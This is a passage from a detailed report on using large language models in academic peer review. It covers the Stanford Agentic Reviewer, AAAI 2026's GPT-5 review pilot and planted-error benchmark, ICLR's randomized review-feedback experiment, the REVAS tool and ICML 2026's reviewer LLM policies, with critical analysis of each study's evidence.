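The stakes are lowest when authors use a tool on their own unfinished paper. They know the work better than anyone, so they can often recognise a mistaken comment immediately, and no one else needs to see the comment. A tool for authors can therefore reasonably cover much more than one question. The worst likely outcome is that they waste time on an unnecessary experiment or trust a clean report too much.

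Jiang and Ng built the Stanford Agentic Reviewer for this purpose after hearing about a student whose paper had been rejected six times in three years, with about six months between rounds of feedback. According to their *Tech Overview*, the system converts the paper to text and writes search queries about its problem, its methods and the results it should be compared with. It searches the preprint server arXiv, picks the most relevant papers and summarises them, reading the full text where the abstract seems insufficient. It then writes a review based on the submission and these summaries. The search might help the system assess novelty, which earlier LLMs did badly, but Jiang and Ng expect less accurate reviews in fields where researchers don't post their work on arXiv.

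They also had the system score papers on seven dimensions, such as originality and the soundness of experiments. They used 150 ICLR submissions to learn how much weight to give each dimension, and tested the result on another 147. The rubric that Li and colleagues tested used equal weights instead. The system's scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 with a human reviewer's, about the same as the 0.41 between two human reviewers. The system was worse than a human reviewer at predicting which papers ICLR accepted. Given a random accepted paper and a random rejected one, it ranked the accepted paper higher about 75% of the time, compared with 84% for one human reviewer's score, though the human scores had helped determine those decisions.

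Authors probably gain more from the comments than from the score. They can't tell from a 5 out of 10 what to fix, and the website shows a score only to those who choose ICLR as their target venue. Jiang and Ng discourage reviewers from using the system in ways that break a conference's rules.

Conferences have started to offer such feedback too. In 2026, ICML ran a program that gave thousands of authors comments from an AI system called the Paper Assistant Tool before peer review. The program's organisers report that authors fixed gaps in their theory and ran new experiments as a result, and they expect better papers to reduce the burden on reviewers. That is possible, but a tool that makes papers easier to finish could also encourage people to submit more of them.

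Feedback before submission stays low-stakes only if the venue doesn't later use the same system to judge the paper. If it did, authors could keep revising until the system gave the paper a higher score, even if the research hadn't improved.

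## Adding a labelled AI review beside the human ones

A venue can also give authors and chairs a full AI review and let people decide how much weight to give it. AAAI did this for its 2026 conference, in what King and Worthington call the largest deployment to date.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the pilot, which ran from August to November 2025. Each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review received one AI review. The researchers built the system they evaluated, and OpenAI, whose model the system used, sponsored the conference and paid for the computing.

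### How the system wrote a review

Earlier studies had found that an LLM reviews papers poorly when simply asked for a review. Biswas and colleagues therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5 go through each paper in five stages, with a different task in each.

| Stage | What GPT-5 assessed | Extra tool |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Whether the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work and the evidence fit together | None |
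| Presentation | Whether a researcher could follow the paper easily | None |
| Evaluations | Whether the comparisons, datasets and statistics support the claims | Python |
| Correctness | Equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables | Python |
| Significance | How the paper compares with closely related published work | Web search |

Each stage built on the results of the earlier ones. GPT-5 could test formulas and code by running them in Python. In early trials the model had misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF, so a text-recognition program converted every paper into structured text, and GPT-5 worked from both versions.

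In the significance stage, GPT-5 had instructions to disregard preprints and cite only published work from relevant venues. This spares authors from having to address unreviewed papers. But in a field as fast-moving as AI, the closest competitor to a new method is often a recent preprint, so the rule probably made the system worse at spotting a lack of novelty.

GPT-5 then combined its findings into a draft with a synopsis, strengths, weaknesses and references. It checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims and factual mistakes, then wrote a final version.

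The team first ran 30% of the papers through the five stages and inspected the output by hand, then processed the rest in parallel. The computing for all 22,977 reviews took less than 24 hours and cost less than $1 per paper.

A second model, o4-mini, checked for reviews that revealed an author's identity, contained offensive or biased language, or lacked a required part. People then inspected every flagged review. They found several papers whose authors had given away their identities, and a few with possible ethical problems, such as breaches of a software licence. However, o4-mini wasn't given the papers, so it couldn't check whether a criticism was true. Apart from GPT-5's self-critique, the system left that check to the people who read the review.

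The reviews contained hardly any invented references. The team ran 100 reviews, with 1,356 citations, through GPTZero's detector, which flagged ten of the citations. The team looked these up and found only one mistake, a real paper listed under the wrong venue.

### What AAAI allowed the AI review to do

AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) set four limits on the AI review. It was clearly labelled, it gave no score or recommendation, it did not replace any human reviewer, and people made every decision. AAAI also allowed its reviewers to use tools to improve the wording of a review but not to generate its content.

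Authors whose papers got far enough in the review process could reply to the AI review as they would to a human one. GPT-5 did not revise its review in response, but the human reviewers could read the reply and take it into account. Reviewers could report a bad AI review to the senior committee, and the organisers could regenerate or remove it. AAAI barred reviewers from copying the AI review's content into their own reviews, but let them say whether they agreed with it.

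According to the FAQ, the AI review was to be factual and leave subjective judgments to people. That is hard to do, because GPT-5 had a stage devoted to assessing significance. An area chair who reads that a method barely differs from two published ones can guess the verdict without a score. Leaving out the score therefore doesn't make the review neutral, though it does stop anyone from averaging the AI's opinion with the human ratings and avoids the problems of inflated and poorly ordered scores.

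After the reviewers had discussed a paper, AAAI used an LLM again to summarise, for the senior committee only, where the reviews agreed and differed. This may have had more influence than its modest role suggests, since a busy chair might read the summary instead of the discussion. The survey had no question about the summary.

### What authors and reviewers thought

AAAI attached an optional questionnaire to every review, human or AI. The University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2025) told participants that the survey was anonymous and would not affect decisions. It received 5,834 responses: 3,075 from authors, 2,184 from reviewers, 550 from senior program committee members (who oversee a paper's reviews at AAAI) and 25 from area chairs. About a third (2,009) concerned AI reviews.

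Respondents rated their agreement with statements about the review from −2 to 2. Biswas and colleagues compared the average ratings of AI and human reviews on nine criteria, and AI reviews did better on six. The table gives the AI reviews' five largest advantages and all three disadvantages.

| Criterion | Better-rated reviews | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors in the paper | AI | 0.67 |
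| Raising points the respondent had not considered | AI | 0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | AI | 0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | AI | 0.49 |
| Thoroughness | AI | 0.48 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | Human | 0.38 |
| Not making technical errors in the review | Human | 0.22 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | Human | 0.11 |

AI reviews were better at finding technical errors and also made more of their own. A reviewer who makes more technical claims will tend to make both more correct ones and more wrong ones. The specialists in the study by Kim and colleagues saw a similar mix in GPT-5.2's reviews.

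Of the respondents, 53.9% called the AI reviews useful as a whole and 20.2% disagreed, while 57.8% said they had expected them to be useful. For future conferences, 61.5% thought AI reviews would be useful and 14.5% did not.

The committee members' answers fit the idea that AI and human reviewers notice different things. 46.6% said the AI review had raised concerns that a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it had missed points that a human would probably have caught. But only 34.4% of authors said the AI review raised important points missing from the human ones, and 37.6% disagreed.

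In 320 written comments, the most frequent complaint specific to the pilot was that the AI reviews were poor at assessing novelty, significance and impact. Others complained of trivial criticisms, excessive length, misreadings of the paper or a poor grasp of the field. One author, who was impressed overall, wrote that the review sometimes leaned towards "exhaustive checklists" instead of identifying what mattered most. People who liked the reviews praised them most often for turning criticisms into concrete revisions.

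Some objections had little to do with the quality of these particular reviews, so a better model wouldn't resolve them. Respondents worried that authors would start writing for the AI, or that researchers would slowly lose the skill of reviewing. Many objected on principle, arguing that AI undermines the trust and human effort on which peer review depends.

### How far to trust the survey

Everyone knew which reviews came from an AI. This could have pushed the ratings either way, since people who object to AI reviewing may have marked the AI reviews down and enthusiasts may have been lenient. Blind comparisons suggest that the label doesn't fully explain the ratings. In the cardiology study discussed earlier, *AI as a peer reviewer* by Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), the editors mostly preferred the AI reviews without knowing which ones were written by AI.

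A more serious problem is that only the human reviews carried a score. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors tend to resent reviews that recommend rejection, and the AI review contained no recommendation. Authors whose papers were rejected in the first round also received the survey along with the rejection. Biswas and colleagues found that authors rated the AI reviews as more thorough whether their papers were accepted or rejected. That is reassuring, but the comparison covers only thoroughness, which is one of nine criteria and the one that length is most likely to inflate.

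The overall averages also mix authors and committee members in different proportions. Authors gave 29% of the responses about AI reviews but 65% of those about human reviews. Suppose authors rated every review 0 and committee members rated every review 1, whether a human or an AI wrote it. The AI reviews would average 0.71 and the human ones 0.35, a gap of 0.37 points even though neither group preferred either kind. This difference in proportions can't explain all of the real gaps, because Biswas and colleagues also analysed the two groups separately and found that authors had the stronger preference for AI reviews. But it does make the exact figures in the table hard to interpret.

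Participation was also low. Even if every response was about a different paper, respondents rated fewer than 9% of the AI reviews, and authors rated at most 2.5%. People with strong opinions either way were probably more likely to respond.

None of this shows whether the AI reviews were accurate. An author who ticks "accurately identified technical errors" may have found a real mistake or may have been persuaded by a confident paragraph. Authors know their papers well, so their opinion is some evidence, but nobody checked a sample of the criticisms to see which were true.

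The AI reviews may also have scored higher partly because they were more consistent. Ratings for thoroughness varied more among human reviews than among AI reviews. Some human reviewers write two careless sentences, which lowers the human average even if the best reviewers beat the AI. An additional AI review helps an author a lot when a human reviewer is careless, but could add almost nothing when the author has three excellent reviewers.

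### The benchmark of planted errors

To measure what the system could detect, Biswas and colleagues had GPT-5.4 plant errors in 120 papers published at the previous year's conference. GPT-5.4 edited the papers' source files, for example by removing an important comparison or misinterpreting some data. This produced 783 altered papers with one error each. The errors fell into five categories matching the system's five stages, whose initials spell the benchmark's name, SPECS.

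The full system then reviewed every altered paper. For comparison, the researchers also generated reviews with a single prompt. An LLM judge counted an error as caught only if it could quote a passage from the review that identified that specific error. The table shows the share of errors caught by the single prompt, by the stage devoted to that kind of error, and by the final review.

| Kind of error | Errors planted | Single prompt | Dedicated stage | Final review |
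|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 52% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 67% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 53% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 61% | 64% |

The final reviews caught 500 of the 783 errors, compared with 336 for the single prompt, so testing an LLM with one simple prompt can badly underestimate what a well-designed system would do. The gain in percentage points was smallest for presentation and correctness, and largest for the story, where a reviewer has to connect claims from different parts of a paper.

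The final review did worse on significance than the stage dedicated to it. GPT-5 had identified some of the errors but left them out of the final review. Survey respondents also complained most about significance, so part of the weakness may lie in how the system chooses which points to include. That should be easier to fix than a lack of knowledge.

A catch rate of 64% is close to that of the error-finding tool in *To Err Is Human*, which detected about 60% of planted errors, according to Scalene (2025), a newsletter about AI and peer review. The tests used different errors, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

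SPECS measures sensitivity but not precision, so a system that listed fifty complaints about every paper would catch many planted errors and not be penalised for its false complaints. Human reviewers did not take the test, so it can't show whether the AI was better than them.

Some of the planted errors also didn't deserve a mention. Two people independently inspected 35 of them and agreed that 22 were worth raising in a review and nine were too minor. They disagreed about the other four. They agreed that only three of the seven presentation errors were worth raising, and only three of the seven significance errors. A sensible reviewer would ignore some of the planted errors and lose marks for it, so the benchmark partly rewards the nitpicking that survey respondents disliked. A team that tuned its system to score well on SPECS could make its reviews more annoying to read.

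The judge itself seems sound. Two further people examined 40 of its verdicts and both considered 39 of them correct.

### Who read the AI review, and when

If people read an AI review before forming their own view, they may look only for the faults it mentions. AAAI protected its reviewers from this but not the people who made the recommendations.

In the first phase, each paper had two human reviews and the AI review. The reviewers could not see the AI review while writing their own. Senior program committee members and area chairs could read it as soon as GPT-5 produced it, possibly before any human review had arrived. The senior program committee members then used all three reviews to recommend which papers should advance to the second phase.

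Papers that advanced got additional human reviewers, who also had to finish their reviews before seeing the AI review. All the reviews then became visible to authors and reviewers at the same time. The authors had a week to respond. The reviewers then discussed the paper for another week and could change their ratings.

These safeguards worked only for papers that reached the second phase. If a senior committee member rejected a paper in the first phase, its authors and human reviewers saw the AI review only when the decision was released. The people most likely to notice that GPT-5 had misread a table therefore couldn't point it out before the decision. Suppose one reviewer likes a paper, the other is lukewarm, and the AI review criticizes the main experiment for lacking a standard comparison that is in fact in an appendix. A chair with a large batch of papers may not look for the comparison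 and could reject the paper because of the false criticism. Letting authors correct factual errors in the AI review before first-phase decisions would be an easy remedy, although it would take a few days from a tight schedule.

It is unknown how often an AI review changed a decision. Among committee members who answered, 13.8% said that it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it had not. If each of three reviewers independently had a 13.8% chance of changing their view, at least one would do so on 36% of papers. The true figure is probably lower, because reviewers of the same paper would tend to react to the same points.

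This number calls for caution for several reasons. About 91% of the committee's responses about AI reviews came from ordinary reviewers, so it is weak evidence about the senior members who had the most power and saw the AI review earliest. For papers in the second phase, the questionnaire went out at the start of the authors' response period, and many reviewers may have answered before the discussion began. People are also not very good at knowing what influenced them. The question didn't cover whether the change was for the better.

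The pilot was not designed to measure how AI reviews affected decisions. Every paper got one, so there was no comparison group, and Biswas and colleagues do not report whether human ratings changed after reviewers saw the AI review. AAAI could have hidden the AI review from the senior committee for a random tenth of the papers and compared the outcomes, especially for borderline cases. In its randomized 2026 experiment, NeurIPS gives some reviewers an LLM to consult and asks area chairs to assess the reviews without knowing who had one.

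AAAI showed that a conference can add AI reviews to every paper quickly and at very little cost, and that most respondents were glad to have them. It is not known whether the conference accepted better papers as a result.

### EMNLP, NEJM AI and AISTATS

The same research programme continued at EMNLP in 2026. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Study Details* (2026), researchers are comparing the usefulness and factual accuracy of reports written by different LLM tools. At AAAI, they compared AI reviews with human ones on the same two criteria. Both studies rely on voluntary surveys, which can measure only how accurate people believe the reviews to be.

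The study's public description does not assign anyone at EMNLP to act on the AI reviews. It states only that taking part in the survey will not affect decisions, so it is unclear whether area chairs read the AI reviews when making those decisions. No results seem to be public yet.

NEJM AI, a medical AI journal from the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, gives AI reviews a larger role. Its Fast Track aims to review selected papers within seven days. According to *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, the editors weigh three opinions, from an associate editor, ChatGPT5 and Gemini 2.5. The editors themselves act on the AI reviews, and a human expert compares the models' opinions with their own.

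On this description, none of the three opinions comes from an outside reviewer. AAAI added an AI review to a full human panel, while NEJM AI's two models partly do the panel's work. It therefore matters more if both models miss the same problem, which is fairly likely given how much AI reviewers overlap. But an associate editor who has formed an opinion of the paper can catch a bad AI criticism much more easily than a conference chair skimming dozens of reviews. The arrangement depends on that editor reading the paper properly, ideally before opening the AI reviews.

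NEJM AI also published its prompts and the models' responses in an appendix to its November 2025 editorial on the process, according to Scalene. AAAI withheld its exact prompts so that authors couldn't tailor papers to them. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders find faults in the process but also helps authors game it. That risk is probably easier to manage for a journal that picks a few papers for special treatment than for a conference with 23,000.

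The journal's editor-in-chief, Kohane, predicts in *A Singular Disruption of Scientific Publishing* that AI will write better reviews than the large majority of current reviewers. If he is right, journals will find it increasingly hard to justify waiting months for a second outside opinion, and the editor may become the only person who reads a paper closely before publication.

AAAI does not appear to have announced whether it kept the AI reviews for its 2027 conference, but the practice has spread to AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics. The AISTATS 2027 *Call for Papers* scheduled the release of "Reviews and AI review" to authors for November 16, 2026, at the start of the rebuttal period. Authors can therefore point out mistakes in the AI review before decisions are due on January 20, 2027.

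## Feedback to reviewers on their draft reviews

When an LLM comments on a reviewer's draft, it assesses the review, and the human reviewer still assesses the paper. AAAI's system instead gave authors and chairs an AI's opinion of the paper.

Reviewers know what they meant, so they can usually judge the LLM's suggestions in seconds. A bad suggestion does little harm, because reviewers can ignore it and the authors never see it. But the LLM can't give reviewers expertise they lack, and a clearer review may still be wrong.

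ICLR ran the largest test of this idea in its 2025 review process. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, the Review Feedback Agent, and a randomized experiment on its effects. The team included ICLR's program chairs.

### How the Review Feedback Agent worked

The agent read each review together with the text of the paper, after the reviewer had submitted the review but before the authors could see it. It did not see the reviewer's scores. It looked for three faults.

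| Fault | Example | What the agent suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Vague comment | The writing "needs polishing" | Say where the problem is, why it matters and what would fix it |
| Misunderstanding of the paper | A complaint about missing results that appear in a later figure | Check whether a quoted passage answers the point |
| Unprofessional remark | A claim that the authors are unfit for research | Criticise the work, not the people |

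A reviewer who called a paper unoriginal without giving reasons got a suggestion to name the closest earlier papers and explain the similarities.

The agent made five calls to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024:

1. Two "actors" separately listed the faulty comments and wrote a suggestion for each.
2. An "aggregator" merged the two lists and removed duplicates.
3. A "critic" checked quotations and factual claims against the paper, and deleted trivial suggestions.
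4. A "formatter" placed each remaining suggestion beside the comment it concerned.

The prompts told the models that most comments were already good enough and that needless feedback would annoy reviewers. They also told the actors to point out a misunderstanding only when certain of it.

The feedback then had to pass four automated reliability tests. Each suggestion had to offer more than praise, address the reviewer and not the authors, add something to the original comment, and have the right format. If the feedback failed, the agent started over. After a second failure, the reviewer received no feedback.

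Thakkar and colleagues present these four tests as protection against hallucination, but none of them checks whether a suggestion is true. That was left to the critic, which was the same model as the actors and so could easily have shared their misreadings.

About an hour after submitting a review, the reviewer received three or four suggestions on average. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see them. The agent could not edit the review and did not respond to the reviewer's changes. Processing a review took about a minute and cost around 50 cents. Before the trial, Zou promised in *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback* that only humans would assess the papers and that the feedback would not be used in acceptance decisions.

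### A vague comment before and after

One reviewer was reviewing a paper on federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. The reviewer objected that three theorems relied on interpolation, "which is considered a strong assumption to have". Interpolation roughly means that one model can fit every device's data perfectly. The authors could do little with this objection because the reviewer hadn't said why the assumption was a problem for their paper.

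The agent suggested that the reviewer explain this, perhaps with examples of problems where the assumption would fail or ideas for relaxing it. In the revised comment, the reviewer acknowledged that the authors had stated when the assumption holds, cited two earlier works that go beyond it, and asked the authors to describe how their algorithm behaves without interpolation or explain why the proof is hard to extend.

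The LLM flagged a gap in the argument and the reviewer used knowledge of the field to fill it, which is how the arrangement should work.

Another example from Thakkar and colleagues is less encouraging. A reviewer had complained that a paper covered image classification but not other visual tasks, such as object detection. The agent suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. This made the comment easier to answer. But the agent was supposed to improve reviewers' existing ideas without adding new ones, and a question about the "unique challenges" of other tasks would suit almost any paper on image classification.

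### What the offer of feedback changed

The researchers randomly divided 11,553 papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. This selected 22,467 reviews for feedback and left 22,364 as a control group. Of the selected reviews, 18,946 received feedback, 2,692 didn't need any, and 829 received none because the feedback failed the reliability tests.

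Reviewers updated 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. This comparison isn't entirely random, because it leaves out reviews that were selected for feedback but didn't receive any because they were already good. Counting those as not updated, reviewers still updated at least 22.4% of all the selected reviews, 13 percentage points more than in the control group. So the feedback led many reviewers to revise, though the control group suggests that about a third of the updates would probably have happened anyway.

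The table makes two comparisons that are easy to confuse. The first two columns of figures show the effect of being selected for feedback. The last two group the reviewers who received feedback by how they chose to respond to it.

| Average number of words | Control group | Selected for feedback | Received it, did not update | Received it, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the review | 7 | 21 | 2 | 80 |
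| In the authors' rebuttal | 807 | 855 | 840 | 896 |
| In the reviewer's replies | 110 | 116 | 115 | 129 |

Being selected for feedback lengthened a review by 14 words on average, about one short sentence. This figure is diluted by all the people who ignored the feedback and by the 15.7% of selected reviews that never received any. (Thakkar and colleagues give 7.9%, which is the share of all reviews in the experiment.)

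The larger figure of 80 words covers only the reviewers who updated their reviews, and they would probably have differed from the others even without the feedback. Reviewers who submitted early were more likely to update, and may have been more conscientious. Control reviewers who updated without prompting also wrote more. If the other control reviewers added two words on average, those who updated must have added about 54. Most of the 80 words may therefore be what people typically add when they revise a review.

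The second comparison can be misleading when applied to scores. Across everyone selected for feedback, average scores changed no more than in the control group. Among reviewers who received feedback, those who had updated their reviews raised their ratings of the paper more during the discussion with the authors, but this does not show that feedback makes reviewers more open to persuasion.

Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer rebuttals and replies as a sign of greater engagement. They may be right, since a specific criticism gives authors more to respond to. But authors wrote 48 more words in response to reviews that had grown by 14 words, and some may have seen this as extra work. We can't tell from length whether the discussion resolved more disagreements.

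Acceptance rates were 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from a small decrease to an increase of about three points. Zou and Thakkar, in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, say this fits the agent's purpose of improving discussion rather than arguing for or against papers. The experiment did not test whether ICLR accepted better papers.

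### How much the reviews improved

Reviewers adopted an estimated 12,222 of the 69,836 suggestions they received, or fewer than one in five. Those who updated their reviews adopted about two-thirds of the suggestions they got. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted the adopted suggestions, and its answers matched the researchers' own labels for 92% of a test set of 222 suggestions.

Two AI researchers compared the original and updated versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the updated version 89% of the time. Zou and Thakkar summarise this as feedback improving review quality "in 89% of the cases", which overstates the result. The sample included only reviews by people who had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them. Most reviewers who got feedback changed nothing, so their reviews can't have improved.

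The updated reviews were also usually longer, and NeurIPS reviewers gave higher ratings even to reviews that researchers had padded with repetition. The new text in the interpolation example is clearly useful, so length probably doesn't explain the whole preference. A fairer test would have compared random reviews from the feedback group with random ones from the control group.

The experiment also provides little evidence about misunderstandings, the fault most likely to cause a wrong decision. The vast majority of suggestions concerned vague comments. The agent rarely pointed out a misunderstanding, because it had to be certain and quote the passage that proved the reviewer wrong. This requirement prevented many false corrections but probably left many mistaken criticisms unflagged.

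### Why reviewers could improve a review and still dislike the tool

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 people who had received the ICLR feedback and interviewed nine of them. Respondents rated the feedback's relevance slightly positively, at 4.5 on a seven-point scale. Their ratings of its usefulness and constructiveness were not clearly different from neutral.

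In the interviews, some reviewers said the tool had made their reviews clearer or more polite but still didn't consider it very useful. One had added two or three sentences because of it, lengthening a review from about 200 words to 250. Chen and colleagues explain that reviewers see their job as judging the research. The reviewers wanted help with the hard parts, such as finding related work or understanding an unfamiliar subfield, but the tool mostly commented on how they had expressed themselves.

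Several reviewers found the suggestions generic. When told to give more detail, one responded, "then tell me how". Another had asked for an extra experiment and explained why it was needed, but the suggestion was to ask the authors why they hadn't done it.

The feedback arrived when reviewers had already submitted their reviews and felt that the work was over, which may partly explain why so many people in the experiment ignored it. One reviewer disliked the tool for acting "like a critic" of a finished draft.

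Of the survey respondents, 78.4% said they had considered revising their reviews and 56.9% said they had done so, about twice the rate in the experiment. The sample therefore probably included unusually engaged reviewers, or people who remembered doing more than they did. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. This is plausible, but the correlation was weak (−0.30) and the only significant one among several that Chen and colleagues tested, so it could be due to chance.

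The survey found no evidence that the feedback made reviewers feel less responsible for their reviews. With only 51 respondents, it could have missed a modest effect.

### REVAS and feedback before submission

ACL Rolling Review has tried to solve the timing problem by letting reviewers ask for feedback while they are still writing. Its *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) describes REVAS, a tool from TU Darmstadt and MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi. Reviewers may paste in their draft list of the paper's weaknesses, revise it in response to the feedback, and run the check again.

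REVAS rates each paragraph of a review on whether it gives authors a clear next step, refers to a specific part of the paper, supports its claims and keeps a respectful tone. A separate check looks for bad reasons to criticize a paper, taken from ACL Rolling Review's reviewer guidelines. One is that the method is too simple. The guidelines point out that researchers should want simple solutions, which tend to be more robust and easier to use.

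This second check covers more than a comment's level of detail. Suppose a reviewer complains that a paper didn't test a tenth dataset. The ICLR agent might have suggested naming the dataset, which would make the request clearer but no more reasonable. Under ACL Rolling Review's guidelines, an extra experiment belongs under "suggestions" unless the paper's claims depend on it. A tool that applies this rule could make a review fairer without making it longer.

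A passage in a review can have several faults at once. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Purkayastha, Wan and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues against the single label per passage used in earlier research. For example, a comment that a method is "too simple and poorly explained" relies on a bad reason and is vague, so the reviewer needs two suggestions. *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive* (2025) instead scores comments from 1 to 5 on four aspects of their usefulness to authors and gives a reason for each score.

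REVAS normally receives only the draft review. This keeps the paper confidential, but the tool can't detect false criticisms. The comment that Table 3 has no error bars is specific and actionable, even if the table has them. A trial feature now lets reviewers attach the paper and checks the review against it.

In a first trial in March 2026, REVAS flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews, and scores improved after the reviewers edited their drafts. But REVAS itself assigned those scores, so the result may show only that people can revise a text until a tool stops flagging it. ACL Rolling Review says a wider evaluation is needed and plans to examine whether authors report fewer problems with reviews. That is a much better measure because it doesn't depend on the tool. However, reviewers choose whether to use REVAS, and those who do may already be more careful, so simply comparing them with everyone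 else would repeat the problem with ICLR's 80 words.

REVAS runs on the university's own computers and doesn't suggest review content or scores. Some respondents to the ICML 2026 survey by Kim and colleagues asked for a similar tool, a private, conference-hosted LLM limited to approved tasks.

### Using LLMs to train reviewers

If reviewers keep making the same mistakes, it may be better to teach them than to correct every review. *Position on LLM-Assisted Peer Review*, published in January 2026, proposes a voluntary course in which an LLM acts as a mentor. Reviewers first learn to tell good reviews from bad ones, then repair drafts with deliberate faults, and finally review a whole paper and receive a report on their work. Those who finish get a certificate.

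The course would teach five principles: fidelity to the paper, clarity, fairness, proportionality and constructiveness. Proportionality means that a criticism should be no harsher than the flaw deserves. The ICLR agent did not check for overly harsh criticism, and a system that mainly prompts reviewers for more detail could make this problem worse by helping them expand a minor complaint into a paragraph that makes it look serious.

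The main objection is that reviewers might come to rely on the LLM and lose the ability to judge a review themselves. The proposal's response is that its suggestions are optional and meant to teach. This is only partly reassuring, because the ICLR suggestions were also optional and at least one reviewer copied them. The second stage of the course is a better safeguard, because reviewers have to find and fix the faults themselves.

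Nobody has tested the course. The ICLR trial can't show whether the course would work, because it measured changes to the review that received feedback, not to the reviewer's next one. A good test would randomly offer the course to some new reviewers and not others, and compare the reviews both groups wrote without help.

The proposal also includes a feedback system for real reviews, similar to ICLR's except that area chairs would see the suggestions too. This would help chairs spot weak reviews, but it would also put more pressure on reviewers to follow the suggestions. A reviewer who thinks a suggestion is wrong might follow it anyway to avoid looking careless.

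### Should an AI supervise reviewers instead?

Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reject the idea of AI as the reviewer's assistant. They argue that people with conflicts of interest can't reliably supervise one another, and that AI systems can't be trusted without oversight. They therefore want humans and AI to work separately and check each other in two phases:

1. An AI writes a review without a score. Several people, who need not be experts, read it and give the paper a score with a justification. They may skim the paper but don't have to.
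2. Human reviewers write reviews without scores. An AI infers a score from each one and flags reviews that seem superficial, too harsh or misguided.

Neither phase has access to the other's results. The area chair sees both sets of results, looks more closely when they differ greatly, and makes the recommendation.

Wang and colleagues tried this on a single paper that ICLR 2025 had rejected. The four original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8, an average of 5.75. ChatGPT 5.1 inferred scores averaging 7.0 from the text of the same reviews. It raised the 3 to a 6 and flagged that review as superficial, inaccurate and misguided. The new area chair still rejected the paper.

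Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an example using one paper can show only that people are able to follow the procedure. Their example also raises a doubt about the inferred scores. They say that the AI inflates scores equally for all papers and that better prompts can correct this, but in their example it added three points to the harshest review's score and only 1.25 on average. Akella and colleagues found a similar pattern when LLMs scored papers, with the largest errors on the weakest ones.

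The ICLR experiment gives Wang and colleagues some support. Nearly three-quarters of the reviewers who received private, optional feedback did not update their reviews. Some probably had good reason, but the careless reviewers who most need the feedback are also likely to ignore it. A flag sent to the area chair would work even if the reviewer did nothing.

But the ICLR trial does not show that an LLM's flags are accurate enough to share with area chairs. Reviewers thought many of the suggestions were generic or mistaken, and they could ignore those without harm. If a chair gives a sound review less weight because of a false flag, the paper's authors may be harmed. Reviewers who resented private criticism would presumably resent it more if their area chair could read it, and conferences would struggle if many of them quit.

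The first phase is harder to defend. People who score a paper from an AI review without reading the paper can't tell whether the AI missed the paper's main flaw. Wang and colleagues expect disagreements among the human supervisors to reveal a misleading review, but if they all rely on the same review, they may well agree and be wrong. In the trial, two reviewers turned to the original paper because they worried about the AI's bias and lack of depth. If every reviewer did this, the phase would save much less time.

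Wang and colleagues recommend starting with the second phase, which needs no change in how conferences assign reviewers. A cautious version could leave out the inferred scores and begin with private feedback, as at ICLR. The area chair would hear about a problem only if the reviewer left a factual error uncorrected and the system could quote the passage that contradicts it. If a reviewer insists that a paper has no ablation study, for example, the chair could check the appendix.

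## How reviewers use LLMs under different rules

Most reviewers who want help from an LLM open ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini themselves instead of waiting for their conference to provide a tool. In an experiment at ICML 2026, Kim, Deng and colleagues, who include the conference's program chairs, tested how two rules for such use affected reviews, then surveyed reviewers about what they had actually done.

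### The two policies

ICML banned LLMs from reviewing in 2025. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain why the organisers then abandoned a single rule. When they surveyed past reviewers in November 2025, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred a policy that allowed some use. About 40% said that without an LLM's help with writing, they would be hampered and might stop reviewing. These figures are rough because the question about preferences got only 74 replies.

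ICML's conservative policy prohibited LLMs at every stage of reviewing, and excused only inadvertent use through tools such as web search and spell checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use an LLM to understand the paper and related work, and to polish their reviews. They could upload the paper if the LLM's provider did not train on their data and limited how long it kept that data. The policy still prohibited "delegation of judgement and critique of the paper to LLMs".

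| Allowed under the permissive policy | Not allowed |
|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions about the paper | Asking for a summary of the paper |
| Asking about background concepts | Asking about its quality, significance, strengths or weaknesses |
| Finding related work and its overlaps with the paper | Asking for key points or an outline for the review |
| Polishing the finished review | Asking for a full review, or for questions to put to the authors |

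Under both policies, reviewers had to read the whole main text themselves.

The permissive policy is meant to separate assistance from judgment, but some of the allowed tasks come close to judgment. A reviewer may ask an LLM which earlier papers overlap with the submission. If it names one with nearly the same method, it has supplied most of what the reviewer needs to judge originality. The organisers prohibited summaries because they thought summaries would undermine human assessment, yet a reviewer could assemble one from the answers to a dozen clarifying questions.

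### How ICML assigned the policies

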